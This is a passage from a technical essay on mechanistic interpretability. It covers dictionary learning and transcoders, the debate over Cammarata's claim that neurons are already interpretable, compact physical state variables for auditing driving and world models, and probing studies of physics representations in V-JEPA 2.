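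Gorton presents these as examples and does not claim that they are typical. In layers 3a and 3b, she also trained each dictionary on only one branch (a group of neurons with filters of the same size) because she expected features to stay within a branch. Later experiments showed that many features in 3b spread across several branches, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of their weight on the branch she had chosen. The entries she found remain valid, but the dictionaries missed others.

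### From activations to computations

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer contains at one moment, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using only a few active dictionary entries. Researchers can then follow these entries from input to output instead of tracing thousands of neurons that may be polysemantic.

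A cross-layer transcoder extends this to all the MLPs in a transformer. An entry reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If *f^(k)* is the list of entry activations at layer *k*, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

$$\hat{m}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k \le \ell} D^{(k \to \ell)} f^{(k)}$$

where the matrix *D^(k→ℓ)* holds the directions that entries at layer *k* write into layer ℓ. Training again balances the prediction error, now summed over layers, against a sparsity penalty. Suppose that a vision transformer detects fur in layer 3 and that layers 4 to 8 merely pass the information along. Separate dictionaries for each layer would list "fur" six times. A cross-layer transcoder can list it once, which makes the resulting circuit much shorter.

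The usual versions don't decompose attention and instead copy the original network's attention weights. This is a large omission for images, because only attention moves information between patches. A transcoder can also predict an MLP's output accurately while computing it through different steps, so accurate prediction doesn't establish that the original network uses the same circuit. Experimenters have to check this by changing the supposed features in the original network and comparing the effects with those the circuit predicts.

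### Would an untrained network pass the same test?

Readable entries in a dictionary may not show that the network learned them. One way to check is to train a sparse autoencoder on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Dictionaries trained on random language transformers do surprisingly well on the usual summary scores. Some entries from trained networks clearly reflect learned computation, but average scores often fail to distinguish dictionaries that contain such entries from those that don't.

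One proposed reason is that the inputs already have a sparse structure, which random weights largely preserve. The same could happen with photographs. Patches of blue sky have similar pixels, so their activations will probably be similar even in a random network, and an autoencoder could find a clear "sky" entry there that reflects the photographs rather than anything the network learned. A useful report on a vision dictionary would therefore compare its scores with those of a dictionary for an untrained copy of the same network.

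The second weakness is that the dictionaries are not unique. Training starts from random directions, and many different dictionaries can achieve nearly the same loss. One run might learn "corgi" and "poodle", while another learns "dog", "short legs" and "curly fur". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a popular account of the field, reports that different teams got different dictionaries from the same language model, and that entries often proved vaguer than they first appeared. An entry labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to God. The account gives no figures for how much the dictionaries differed, so it shows only that the problem exists.

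An auditor usually wants to know whether a classifier lacks a particular feature, such as one for a source tag in the corner of a photograph. If a dictionary trained with another random seed might include that feature, its absence from one dictionary is very weak evidence that the classifier lacks it, even if both dictionaries are accurate.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes going back to the neurons instead. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, argues that the field misread its own main examples. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and it has not been peer reviewed.

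Cammarata's first example is a neuron that responds to cats and cars. He had seen its pictures hundreds of times before he asked what they might have in common, and the answer was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables excite it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't.

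Cammarata objects that if the network had hidden the car signal among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read it back out, and he says none does. He adds that this was the only such circuit the team ever showed, that he never saw another, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second. He attributes the dog neurons' use of the car signal to ordinary generalisation and composition. In another passage of the essay, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, he counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. It would make sense for a car detector to feed a neuron for "facing left" even if most of the things that face left in ImageNet are dogs.

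He calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches from its first meaning into neighbouring ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would find these meanings unrelated, because they would not have seen how each led to the next.

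The most substantial evidence comes from retraining. The team had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, which later designers fixed for other reasons. He trained a version with such improvements, with the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of its last-layer neurons are easily interpretable. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible throughout. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where the larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars, but they did not mix unrelated things.

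This last result is hard to explain by superposition. If networks combine unrelated features because they run out of neurons, a much smaller network should do so more. The toy models suggest a possible explanation, since they also dropped features when space was short, but dropping a feature is different from merging it with the features most closely related to it.

Cammarata extends the claim to language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on the thresholds for what counts as one job and for how weak an activation can be and still be included.

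### What the critics dispute

The essay drew extravagant praise, including from OpenAI staff, but interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he found the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic. In Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

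Nanda's complaint about definitions is the hardest to answer, because with enough freedom in the wording, almost any collection has something in common. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, in a sympathetic commentary, imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. The example is meant to show that a seemingly random collection can follow a sensible rule, but it also shows how easily a reader could invent a rule afterwards. A description like "V shape" is useful when it predicts the neuron's response to pictures chosen in advance. The flames and the snail's shell are the right kind of evidence, but they would be stronger evidence if someone other than the author had picked them after the description was fixed.

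Cammarata may have already conceded part of this point. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata amended the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and a weak source for such a detail. If the report is correct, the V shape explains why cats and cars share a neuron, but the neuron detects more than that shape. A good test would be whether the neuron responds to a round-fronted car.

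The new figures are hard to compare with earlier ones because both the tools and the standard changed. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI counted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, as interpretable. Hindustan Times reports his new estimate for the same model as about 70%, from a random sample of 500 neurons. As thezvi points out, the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The essay's 99 to 100% comes from a classifier that Cammarata retrained himself, so it does not describe the networks that an auditor will meet. The control that counted against the dictionaries would be just as useful here, to show how many neurons in an untrained network the same readers and tools would credit with one main job.

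Even a correct label for every neuron would leave much unexplained. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that nobody could guarantee the picture was complete, because a neuron for pointed objects might do something different when it fires together with another neuron. According to Newsroom America, Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, but he argues that explanations constrain one another. Once most of a network is mapped, a wrong label should conflict with the neurons around it, so mapping everything may be easier than finding one feature among thousands of unknowns. This is plausible for a small image classifier, where he has come closest to mapping everything, but he calls the broader hope highly speculative.

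### An experiment that would separate the two views

Both sides agree that some neurons respond to several things, but they disagree about why those things share a neuron. The quickest test would use the original car circuit. An experimenter could show InceptionV1 photographs of cars, find the pattern that the car detector adds across the dog neurons, and remove only that pattern. As a control, the experimenter would remove random patterns of equal size from the same neurons. If later layers read the car from the pattern, removing it should lower the score for cars much more than removing the random patterns does. If Cammarata is right that nothing reads the pattern, the two should have about the same effect.

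A single circuit cannot settle the general question. For that, one could borrow the main advantage of the toy models, which is knowing the true features, and apply it to pictures. Suppose that researchers draw 1,000 small symbols, measure in advance how similar each pair looks, and paste them rarely and independently into ordinary photographs. They train a network to name the symbols and force the information through one layer, whose width varies from 2,000 neurons down to 100. They repeat each width with ten random seeds. The two views predict different outcomes:

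| Measurement | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols that share a neuron | Often look unrelated | Look alike, or form a chain of resemblances |
| Same groupings under another seed | Rarely | Often |
| Effect of a narrower layer | More unrelated sharing, with most symbols still told apart | Coarser groups, with lookalikes confused first |
| What the next layer reads | Combinations that cancel interference | The property that the grouped symbols share |

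The researchers would then describe the neurons and the sparse autoencoder's entries, and use each set of descriptions to predict the effects of interventions on new pictures. An untrained copy of the network would provide the baseline. Most likely, some neurons would be readable while other activations would need decomposition, with the balance depending on how rare the symbols are and how narrow the layer is. Even this mixed result would help an auditor by showing when it is safe to read neurons directly.

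A quantity that varies continuously may fit neither view. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes a third possibility, that a visual concept occupies a small subspace of several dimensions. The subspace for a rabbit, for instance, would represent its ears in one part and its face in another. Goodfire has published an animation of a walking wolf in which the activations, plotted within such a subspace, move as the animal does. The animation can't show that the network uses this motion, but it suggests that a readable position might be a point that moves through a few dimensions as the wolf crosses the frame. A sparse autoencoder would tend to split that path into many separate features, much as InceptionV1 divides the angle of a curve among ten neurons, and an auditor would have to recombine them to recover the wolf's position.

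## Why would an auditor want a compact physical state?

The wolf's position has an advantage over a feature such as "fur", because anyone can check it with a tape measure, without consulting the network. Position is a state variable, meaning one of the few quantities that together are enough to predict how a physical system evolves. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, require a set of state variables to be "complete and non-redundant". In their pendulum example, a video frame of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours holds 49,152 numbers, but the arm's angle and angular velocity are enough to predict the swing. A single frame isn't enough, because it doesn't show how fast the arm is moving or in which direction.

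A ball rolling across a floor is almost as simple. A clip of 16 colour frames, each 256 by 256 pixels, holds 16 × 256 × 256 × 3 = 3,145,728 numbers. The ball's position and velocity in the plane come to four, and over a short time Δ*t* they change by a simple rule:

$$x' = x + v_x\,\Delta t, \qquad y' = y + v_y\,\Delta t, \qquad v_x' = v_x, \qquad v_y' = v_y$$

If friction slows the ball, the rule must also include a friction coefficient. The coefficient stays fixed while the ball rolls, so physicists treat it as a parameter of the system rather than part of the state.

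### Four properties of a compact state

The phrase "compressed and interpretable" runs together four properties, and a network can have some of them without the others.

One property of a compact state is that it has few dimensions. Chen and colleagues define a system's intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of independent variables that fully describes its state. To estimate it, they trained a network to predict the next frames of a video, collected the activations from its narrowest layer, and examined how they were spaced. The number of activations within a small distance *r* of any point grows in proportion to *r*^*d*, where *d* is the dimension. Doubling *r* therefore doubles the number of neighbours if the activations lie along a curve, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 16 if the state has four variables, as the ball's does. They tested this method on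 nine systems, from pendulums to flames, and report accurate estimates wherever the true dimension is known.

A state with the right number of variables may still be unreadable, so an auditor also wants one variable per physical quantity. Suppose a ball moves along a line with position *x* and velocity *v*, and a network stores *z₁* = *x* + 2*v* and *z₂* = *x* − *v*. Both quantities can be recovered from the pair, since *v* = (*z₁* − *z₂*)/3 and *x* = *z₂* + *v*. But someone who watched *z₁* alone couldn't tell whether the ball had moved or sped up. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) looks for state variables that capture the dynamics and that people can also interpret.

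The variables must also be sufficient for prediction. Chen and colleagues suggest that a pendulum's kinetic and potential energies could replace its angle and angular velocity. Strictly speaking, the two energies don't show whether the arm is rising or falling, so they can't predict even their own next values. They are few and perfectly readable, but insufficient. (Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, builds sufficiency into its "causal states", which group together all histories that have the same predicted future.)

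Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, combine these requirements in a definition. They call a world model physically interpretable if some map ν takes its internal state *z* to the smallest set of physical variables that describes the environment, and if

$$\nu(\mathrm{dyn}(z)) = \mathrm{dyn}_{\mathrm{phys}}(\nu(z))$$

where dyn is the network's own step forward in time and dyn_phys is the true physical one. For the ball, one could let the network advance its internal state and then read off the position, or read off the position and velocity first and apply the laws of motion. Both routes must give the same answer.

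A map that meets this definition doesn't show that the model uses the variables, and neither does a successful probe. A network could carry two copies of the ball's state, and ν could read one while the part that draws the next frame depends only on the other. Use is therefore a separate property. Trained networks may lack some of the four properties. For example, in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found the direction of motion spread over dozens of dimensions in large video encoders.

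### What an auditor could do with four numbers

If a network predicts the ball's path from a four-number state, an auditor could enumerate the possible states. With 100 values for each variable, there are 100 million combinations, which a computer can work through. It could not work through every possible clip, because the number of clips has about 7.6 million digits when each of a clip's 3,145,728 numbers can take 256 brightness levels.

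The auditor could also compare the internal values with measured ones. This is more informative than comparing predicted frames with real frames, because similar pixels can correspond to very different physical states, as Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) note in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*. For example, a ball ten pixels wide covers about 0.1% of a 256 by 256 frame, so a prediction that puts it on the wrong side of the room still gets more than 99.7% of the pixels right. The same mistake in the internal position would be an obvious error of, say, two metres.

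The auditor would next run a counterfactual test to check whether the model uses its internal velocity variable. If it does, doubling that velocity and leaving everything else unchanged should make the predicted ball travel twice as far in the same time.

Finally, a monitor could watch the state while the system runs. Mao and colleagues give the example of a safety monitor that detects when a vehicle is about to enter an occupied lane and intervenes. This rule is easy to write using positions and velocities, but practically impossible to write using pixels. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) also notes that many safety properties concern state variables rather than images. To warn in time, a monitor has to look ahead, so for this use the auditor depends on the state being sufficient for prediction.

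### A car that brakes too late

Consider a car whose network decides from camera images when to brake for a stationary obstacle. Ignoring reaction time, a car with speed *v* and constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 10 m/s with a deceleration of 5 m/s², that is 10 m. Now suppose that the network's internal value for the speed is 8 m/s. It plans for 64/10 = 6.4 m, starts braking 6.4 m from the obstacle, and hits it at 6 m/s.

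An auditor who can read the internal speed can compare it with a calibrated speedometer on an empty road and find the error before any collision. The auditor can also use the formula to work out how much error to tolerate. For example, a value 0.5 m/s too low shortens the planned distance by about 1 m.

A braking test would show that the car brakes late, but late braking could have another cause. The network might have the right speed but assume a braking deceleration of 7.8 m/s² when the real figure is 5 m/s², which also gives a planned distance of 6.4 m. If the internal speed is always 20% too low, the two faults produce the same planned distance at every speed, so an auditor could not tell them apart by running more of these tests, but could by reading the internal speed. To confirm the diagnosis, the auditor could set the internal speed to 10 m/s and check that the planned distance rises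 to 10 m.

The closest real counterpart is *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), which used probes to study how driving models represent surrounding vehicles. The models had learned to suppress clearly irrelevant vehicles, but in near-collisions they failed to emphasise the dangerous ones early enough. A better overall driving score was not enough to show that a model had learned to emphasise dangerous vehicles in time. In intervention experiments, making the models' internal predictions more accurate moved their plans towards safer trajectories, which suggests that the models use these predictions when planning.

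### When a short explanation gives a guarantee

The auditor in this example still tests particular speeds and hopes that the rest behave similarly. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest formal link between a short explanation and a guarantee over all inputs, though its task is unrelated to vision. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so they could run every one and measure the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

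They then found that each network's single attention head gives every integer about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer one below it and copies whatever it attends to. The largest integer therefore dominates the output.

To turn this explanation into a proof, they wrote a program that calculates a number *b* from a network's weights, and proved mathematically that *b* can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Where the explanation leaves something out, the program assumes the values that would hurt the network most. A poor explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, only a weak one. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and wrote 102 versions that rely on the explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

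| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Free parameters left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network, and the small effect of the integers' order | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the extra attention to larger integers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 2¹³ | 70.2% |

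The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee much more. Understanding the network can also improve the guarantee without lengthening the proof. One refinement in the sub-cubic proof uses the finding that some components barely vary, and without it the guarantee drops to 34.9% for about the same number of operations. Among proofs that made the same simplification, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks it fitted better. Gross and colleagues also tested their approach on 604 further models with lists of other lengths.

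The main obstacle to guaranteeing a network's behavior from a simplified description is that small errors accumulate. One study simplified three of a network's matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. The networks in that study had one layer and no MLP, and the problem would probably be worse in deeper networks.

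Later work has removed some of these limits. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained the MLP in networks that add two numbers modulo 59. Each neuron computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral. This explanation let the researchers bound the MLP's error without running every input. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare explanations of networks that learn to combine permutations. Two earlier groups had published different explanations, and neither yielded a useful guarantee. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time that brute force takes. The saving is modest, and more than half the networks lack such a strong guarantee, but the proofs gave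 the researchers a better reason than plausibility to prefer one explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for any causal account of a network because it measures accuracy and simplicity together.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, bring formal guarantees to vision models, though for a different claim. They prove that a circuit *C* agrees with the full network *G* on every picture *z* within a distance ε of a reference picture *x*:

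$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert z - x \rVert \le \epsilon$$

Earlier methods found circuits by testing sample pictures, and those circuits could stop matching the network after tiny changes to a picture. Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can seem as small as possible when it isn't. In one toy network, removing any single part of a three-part circuit breaks it, but removing two particular parts together leaves a one-part circuit that works perfectly. Their guarantee makes a circuit more trustworthy as a description of the network, but the network may still be wrong about the picture.

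For the braking car, a compact proof could plausibly cover the step from internal speed and distance to the brake command, which involves few variables. The step from camera images to the internal speed is much harder to cover. Gross and colleagues could list every input, but *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* points out that there is no established mathematical description of the images a camera might capture in the real world.

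### Objections and replies

A model's internal estimate of speed may match the speedometer perfectly and still play no part in braking. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a planner that drives from a single camera. Without supervision, they found groups of entries that matched the intended route, the vehicle's speed and its braking, and recovered the intended route with 98.3% accuracy. They also trained a small add-on module on these entries, which reduced the error in choosing a trajectory by 3.44% and did better than the same module without them. These results show that the activations contain useful information, but the improvement comes from the new module, so it doesn't show that the original planner used its speed entries. The counterfactual test addresses this objection, and a readout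 that has not passed it should carry little weight in an audit.

A compact state may also omit the cause of a failure. Suppose the network has the speed right, but the road is icy and the brakes achieve only 2 m/s². The car needs 25 m to stop, but its plan allows only 10 m. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their physical variables exclude unmodelled friction, background motion and other moving objects, which end up in the visual part of the representation. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) adds that the predictions of driving models often depend on learned correlations that may not be causal. Such a correlation could trigger the brakes even when every speed and position reading is correct.

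An auditor can test for some omissions by holding the state variables fixed and replacing the remaining activations with those from other scenes. If the brake command changes, the network is using information outside the state variables. This test would reveal reliance on a misleading correlation but not a failure to account for ice, because a network that ignores ice gives the same command with or without it. To find that fault, the auditor has to know enough physics to notice that friction is missing from the state variables.

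Forcing a network into a few variables can also reduce its accuracy. When Chen and colleagues shrank the narrowest layer of their video predictor directly to the intrinsic dimension, its predictions broke down. They had to train a wider layer first and compress its contents with a second network. The resulting variables gave stable predictions over long periods, while wider representations often produced blurred frames or an empty background after a few steps. An auditor could leave the original predictor alone and read the state from the second network, without reducing the predictor's accuracy. But the original predictor still makes its predictions from the wide layer, so the auditor would again have to show that the predictor uses the variables.

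The hardest objection is that a separate tracker and ordinary behavioural tests may already be enough. If a car brakes late, a regulator can reject it without knowing why, and an emergency brake can act on radar alone. Researchers can also get some of the benefits of a low-dimensional state without finding one inside the network. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trained a second model to turn a low-dimensional state into a camera image and connected it to the controller. Formal tools could then check the combined system over the possible states instead of all possible images. The guarantee covers only images that the second model can produce, but it requires no readable variable inside the controller.

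This objection seems right if the auditor only has to accept or reject the car. An internal reading is more useful for judging a repair. Suppose the developer responds to the late braking by lowering the braking deceleration used by the network to 3.2 m/s². The planned braking distance at 10 m/s becomes 64/6.4 = 10 m, and the car passes the braking test at every speed. But its internal speed is still 20% too low, so the network predicts that the car will reach a crossing 20 m ahead in 2.5 seconds, when it actually takes 2. An auditor could find this error on an empty road by comparing the internal speed with the speedometer, while behavioural tests would find it only if someone had thought to include a crossing.

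## Do video encoders represent motion in compact variables?

An auditor can compare a network's internal estimate of speed with a speedometer only if the network has such an estimate, and developers of large video networks do not usually build one in. Much of the evidence on whether training produces one anyway comes from Meta's V-JEPA and its successor, V-JEPA 2. An encoder turns a video into activations, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the activations for parts of the video hidden during training. The training uses no labels and no supplied laws of physics.

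V-JEPA's predictions still reflect some facts about objects. Psychologists test infants by staging an impossible event and watching for surprise. In Quanta Magazine's (2025) example, a board sweeps through the spot where a hidden glass should be, and many six-month-olds react. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, measured V-JEPA's "surprise" as its prediction error:

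$$S = \lVert p(f(V_{\text{past}})) - f'(V_{\text{future}}) \rVert_1$$

Here *f* is the encoder, *p* the predictor and *f′* a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The model gets a pair of videos right if *S* is larger for the impossible one. V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but on only 66% and 62% in two other collections, where guessing gives 50%. These are best-case figures, because the experimenters chose the number of past frames that worked best for each property. The model did well when objects vanished or changed shape and was close to chance on collisions. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used harder scenes, with realistic settings and moving cameras. V-JEPA 2, which scored 87.2% on the original IntPhys, scored 56.4% on these scenes, while people scored 92.4%.

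### The Physics Emergence Zone

These scores don't show what happens inside the encoder. Joseph and colleagues looked for physical information in each layer of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels, and of the Large, Huge and Giant versions of V-JEPA 2. They left the encoders unchanged, averaged each layer's activations over the whole clip, and trained linear probes to tell possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. The videos come in pairs that are identical until one frame, when an object vanishes, a cube turns into a cone, or a path reverses, so the probes can't rely on colour or texture. They also used a more powerful type of probe that read the patches separately.

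In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy was about 50% in the early layers and rose to 85–95% roughly a third of the way through. Joseph and colleagues call this stretch the Physics Emergence Zone, which lies around layer 8 of 24 in V-JEPA 2 Large. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and then declined towards the output. The rise occurred at the same depth for all three kinds of violation. VideoMAE-v2 Giant showed a similar rise, but smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 did not reliably show one. A probe for detecting shuffled frames also showed the jump, but probes for counting objects, classifying actions and labelling still photographs did not. The transition seems to concern tasks that depend on the order of events.

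Other studies have partly confirmed the pattern. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reproduced it in V-JEPA 2 Large and found the strongest physical signal at middle to late depth in three video generators. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli et al., 2026) probed several V-JEPA and VideoMAE models at four depths. On IntPhys 2, it counted a scene as correct only if a probe rated both possible clips above both impossible ones, which a random ranking achieves one time in six. A small nonlinear probe on V-JEPA 2 got 16% of scenes correct at a quarter of the model's depth and 54% at three quarters. On another benchmark, accuracy for V-JEPA 2 was highest at the final layer. Early layers therefore seem to be weak in general, but the decline towards the output may depend on the videos and the probe.

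A probe also has an advantage over the model, because it is trained on labels that mark which videos are impossible. VideoMAE-v2 Giant scored only 59.4% on IntPhys when Bordes and colleagues used its prediction error to measure surprise. The model's activations evidently contain information about plausibility that its predictions hardly reflect.

### Five predictions of a physics engine

Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about how people judge physical events. One camp holds that the mind runs an approximate simulation with a few reusable state variables, much like the physics engine in a video game. The other holds that people use separate rules of thumb for different situations. Joseph and colleagues turned the physics-engine view into five predictions about the encoders. (The table uses "heading" for the direction in which an object moves, to keep it apart from directions in activation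 space.)

| A physics engine would | What Joseph and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Compute velocity first and derive acceleration from it | Acceleration is readable as early as velocity |
| Store horizontal and vertical velocity | Speed and heading fit the activations better |
| Reuse the same motion variables for different judgements | Heading and plausibility overlap no more than chance |
| Need few dimensions for each variable | Heading takes dozens |
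| Keep each object's motion in its own place | Patches all over the frame carry the ball's heading |

They conclude that the encoders have no compact, reusable physical state. The encoders failed all five tests, but this is less convincing than it sounds because some of the tests are much weaker than others.

### Speed, heading and acceleration

To test for particular variables, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a ball rolling at constant velocity without friction, using seven starting positions for each combination of eight headings and seven speeds. As in the earlier rolling-ball example, four numbers are enough to describe the ball's state.

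Probes could read speed from the earliest layers onwards, but heading only from the Physics Emergence Zone. Speed is probably available so early because V-JEPA 2 groups frames in pairs before the first layer, so every patch already captures some change between frames. An encoder that takes one frame at a time lacks this advantage, an objection that *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) raises to world models that use such encoders.

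In the early layers of V-JEPA 2 Large, information about heading is spread across patches and tied to particular places in the frame. Between layers 7 and 8, individual patches begin to carry it, and a probe trained on one half of the frame begins to work on the other half. The horizontal and vertical components of velocity also become much easier to decode around this depth, as expected, since both depend on heading. This is reasonable evidence that the early layers represent speed but not full velocity.

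The evidence on acceleration is much weaker. Joseph and colleagues used a separate set of 280 clips, in which the ball starts at rest and a constant force pushes it for *T* = 0.67 seconds. Its average speed is then

$$\bar{v} = \frac{aT}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{2\bar{v}}{T} = 3\bar{v}$$

in metres and seconds. A ball that accelerates at 6 m/s², for example, averages 2 m/s. In these clips, acceleration is simply average speed multiplied by three, so a probe that could read the speed could report the acceleration perfectly. It is no surprise that the two become readable together. To find out whether the encoder derives one from the other, an experimenter would need balls that have the same average speed but accelerate by different amounts.

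### How many dimensions does heading take?

To count dimensions, Joseph and colleagues trained a linear probe for heading, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probes performed close to chance. If the rows of *X* are the activations for each clip and the columns of *Q_k* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that probe *k* used, each round computes

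$$X^{(k+1)} = X^{(k)} - X^{(k)} Q_k Q_k^{\top}$$

By this count, plausibility takes about 20 dimensions in the Physics Emergence Zone, and heading takes about 40 to 50, rising to as many as 80 near the output.

A small example shows why the count can come out too high. Suppose that two neurons respond to the speed *s* of a ball and the brightness *b* of the floor:

$$a_1 = s + b, \qquad a_2 = b$$

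In a simple example, one neuron has activation *a*₁ = *s* + *b* and another has *a*₂ = *b*, where *s* is speed and *b* is brightness. Brightness varies independently of speed, with half the standard deviation. A probe can recover speed exactly by computing *a*₁ − *a*₂. Removing the probe's direction leaves both neurons with the value *s*/2 + *b*, from which a second probe can still explain half of the variance in speed. Removing the second probe's direction leaves nothing. The procedure therefore counts two dimensions, although speed affects the activations along only one, since raising *s* by 1 adds 1 to the first neuron and nothing to the second. The first probe had to subtract brightness, so its direction differed from the one along which speed acts, and removing it left some information about speed behind.

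The ball clips offer a better bound because they contain only eight headings. Averaging the activations for each heading gives eight points, which always fit within seven dimensions, just as three points fit within a plane. Removing those seven dimensions would make the eight averages coincide, and no linear probe fitted to those clips by least squares could then do better than guessing. The 40 to 50 dimensions therefore partly reflect how the probes were chosen. With only about 310 training clips for activations with 1,024 dimensions, each probe probably also fitted some noise and removed less of the signal than it could have. An appendix with a different stopping rule lists 136 dimensions at layer 8 and 114 at layer 3, which is well before heading becomes easy to read.

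Redundancy may account for some of the rest. As Joseph and colleagues removed successive probes, accuracy for heading fell and recovered in a sawtooth pattern. They interpret this as paired sine and cosine features, repeated through the activations. Twenty copies of the same two numbers would give a count of 40, even though two numbers are enough to describe the variable. An auditor could read the variable from any one copy, and would have trouble only when trying to change all of them.

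They also found neurons that prefer particular headings. Across the population, the preferences cover the full circle, much as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 cover the possible orientations of a curve. They fitted each neuron's response to the heading θ with a smooth wave that peaks at its preferred heading φ_j:

$$a_j = b_j + g_j\cos(\theta - \varphi_j) = b_j + (g_j\cos\varphi_j)\cos\theta + (g_j\sin\varphi_j)\sin\theta$$

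Every such neuron is a weighted sum of the same two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. The combined activity of even a thousand of them would trace a circle in a two-dimensional plane, so a representation can involve many neurons without being high-dimensional. However, when Joseph and colleagues changed only the activations within that plane, the decoded heading did not shift as intended, so the probes must have been using activity outside the plane.

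### Steering the heading

Their main evidence that the extra dimensions matter comes from steering, in which they changed the activations so that the probes would decode a chosen heading. At layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, changing the activations along all the probe directions brought the decoded heading to within 0.5° of the target. Using a single probe left an error of over 80°. This is barely less than the average error of about 90° expected without steering, since the clips' headings were spread evenly around the circle.

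The procedure solves for activations on which all the steering probes output the target, so the 0.5° figure is less impressive than it sounds. In a stricter check, described in an appendix, the researchers trained the steering probes on 240 clips, altered the activations for 103 others, and read the result with a separate probe trained only on those 103. The error fell from 82.9° to 11.9° with 20 steering probes, but stayed above 50° with five or fewer. This is good evidence that the change affects more than the outputs of the probes used to make it.

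But the experiment still used a probe to read the final result, so it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 would predict a different path for the ball, which an auditor's counterfactual test requires. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) has since gone beyond probing VideoMAE and intervened on it.

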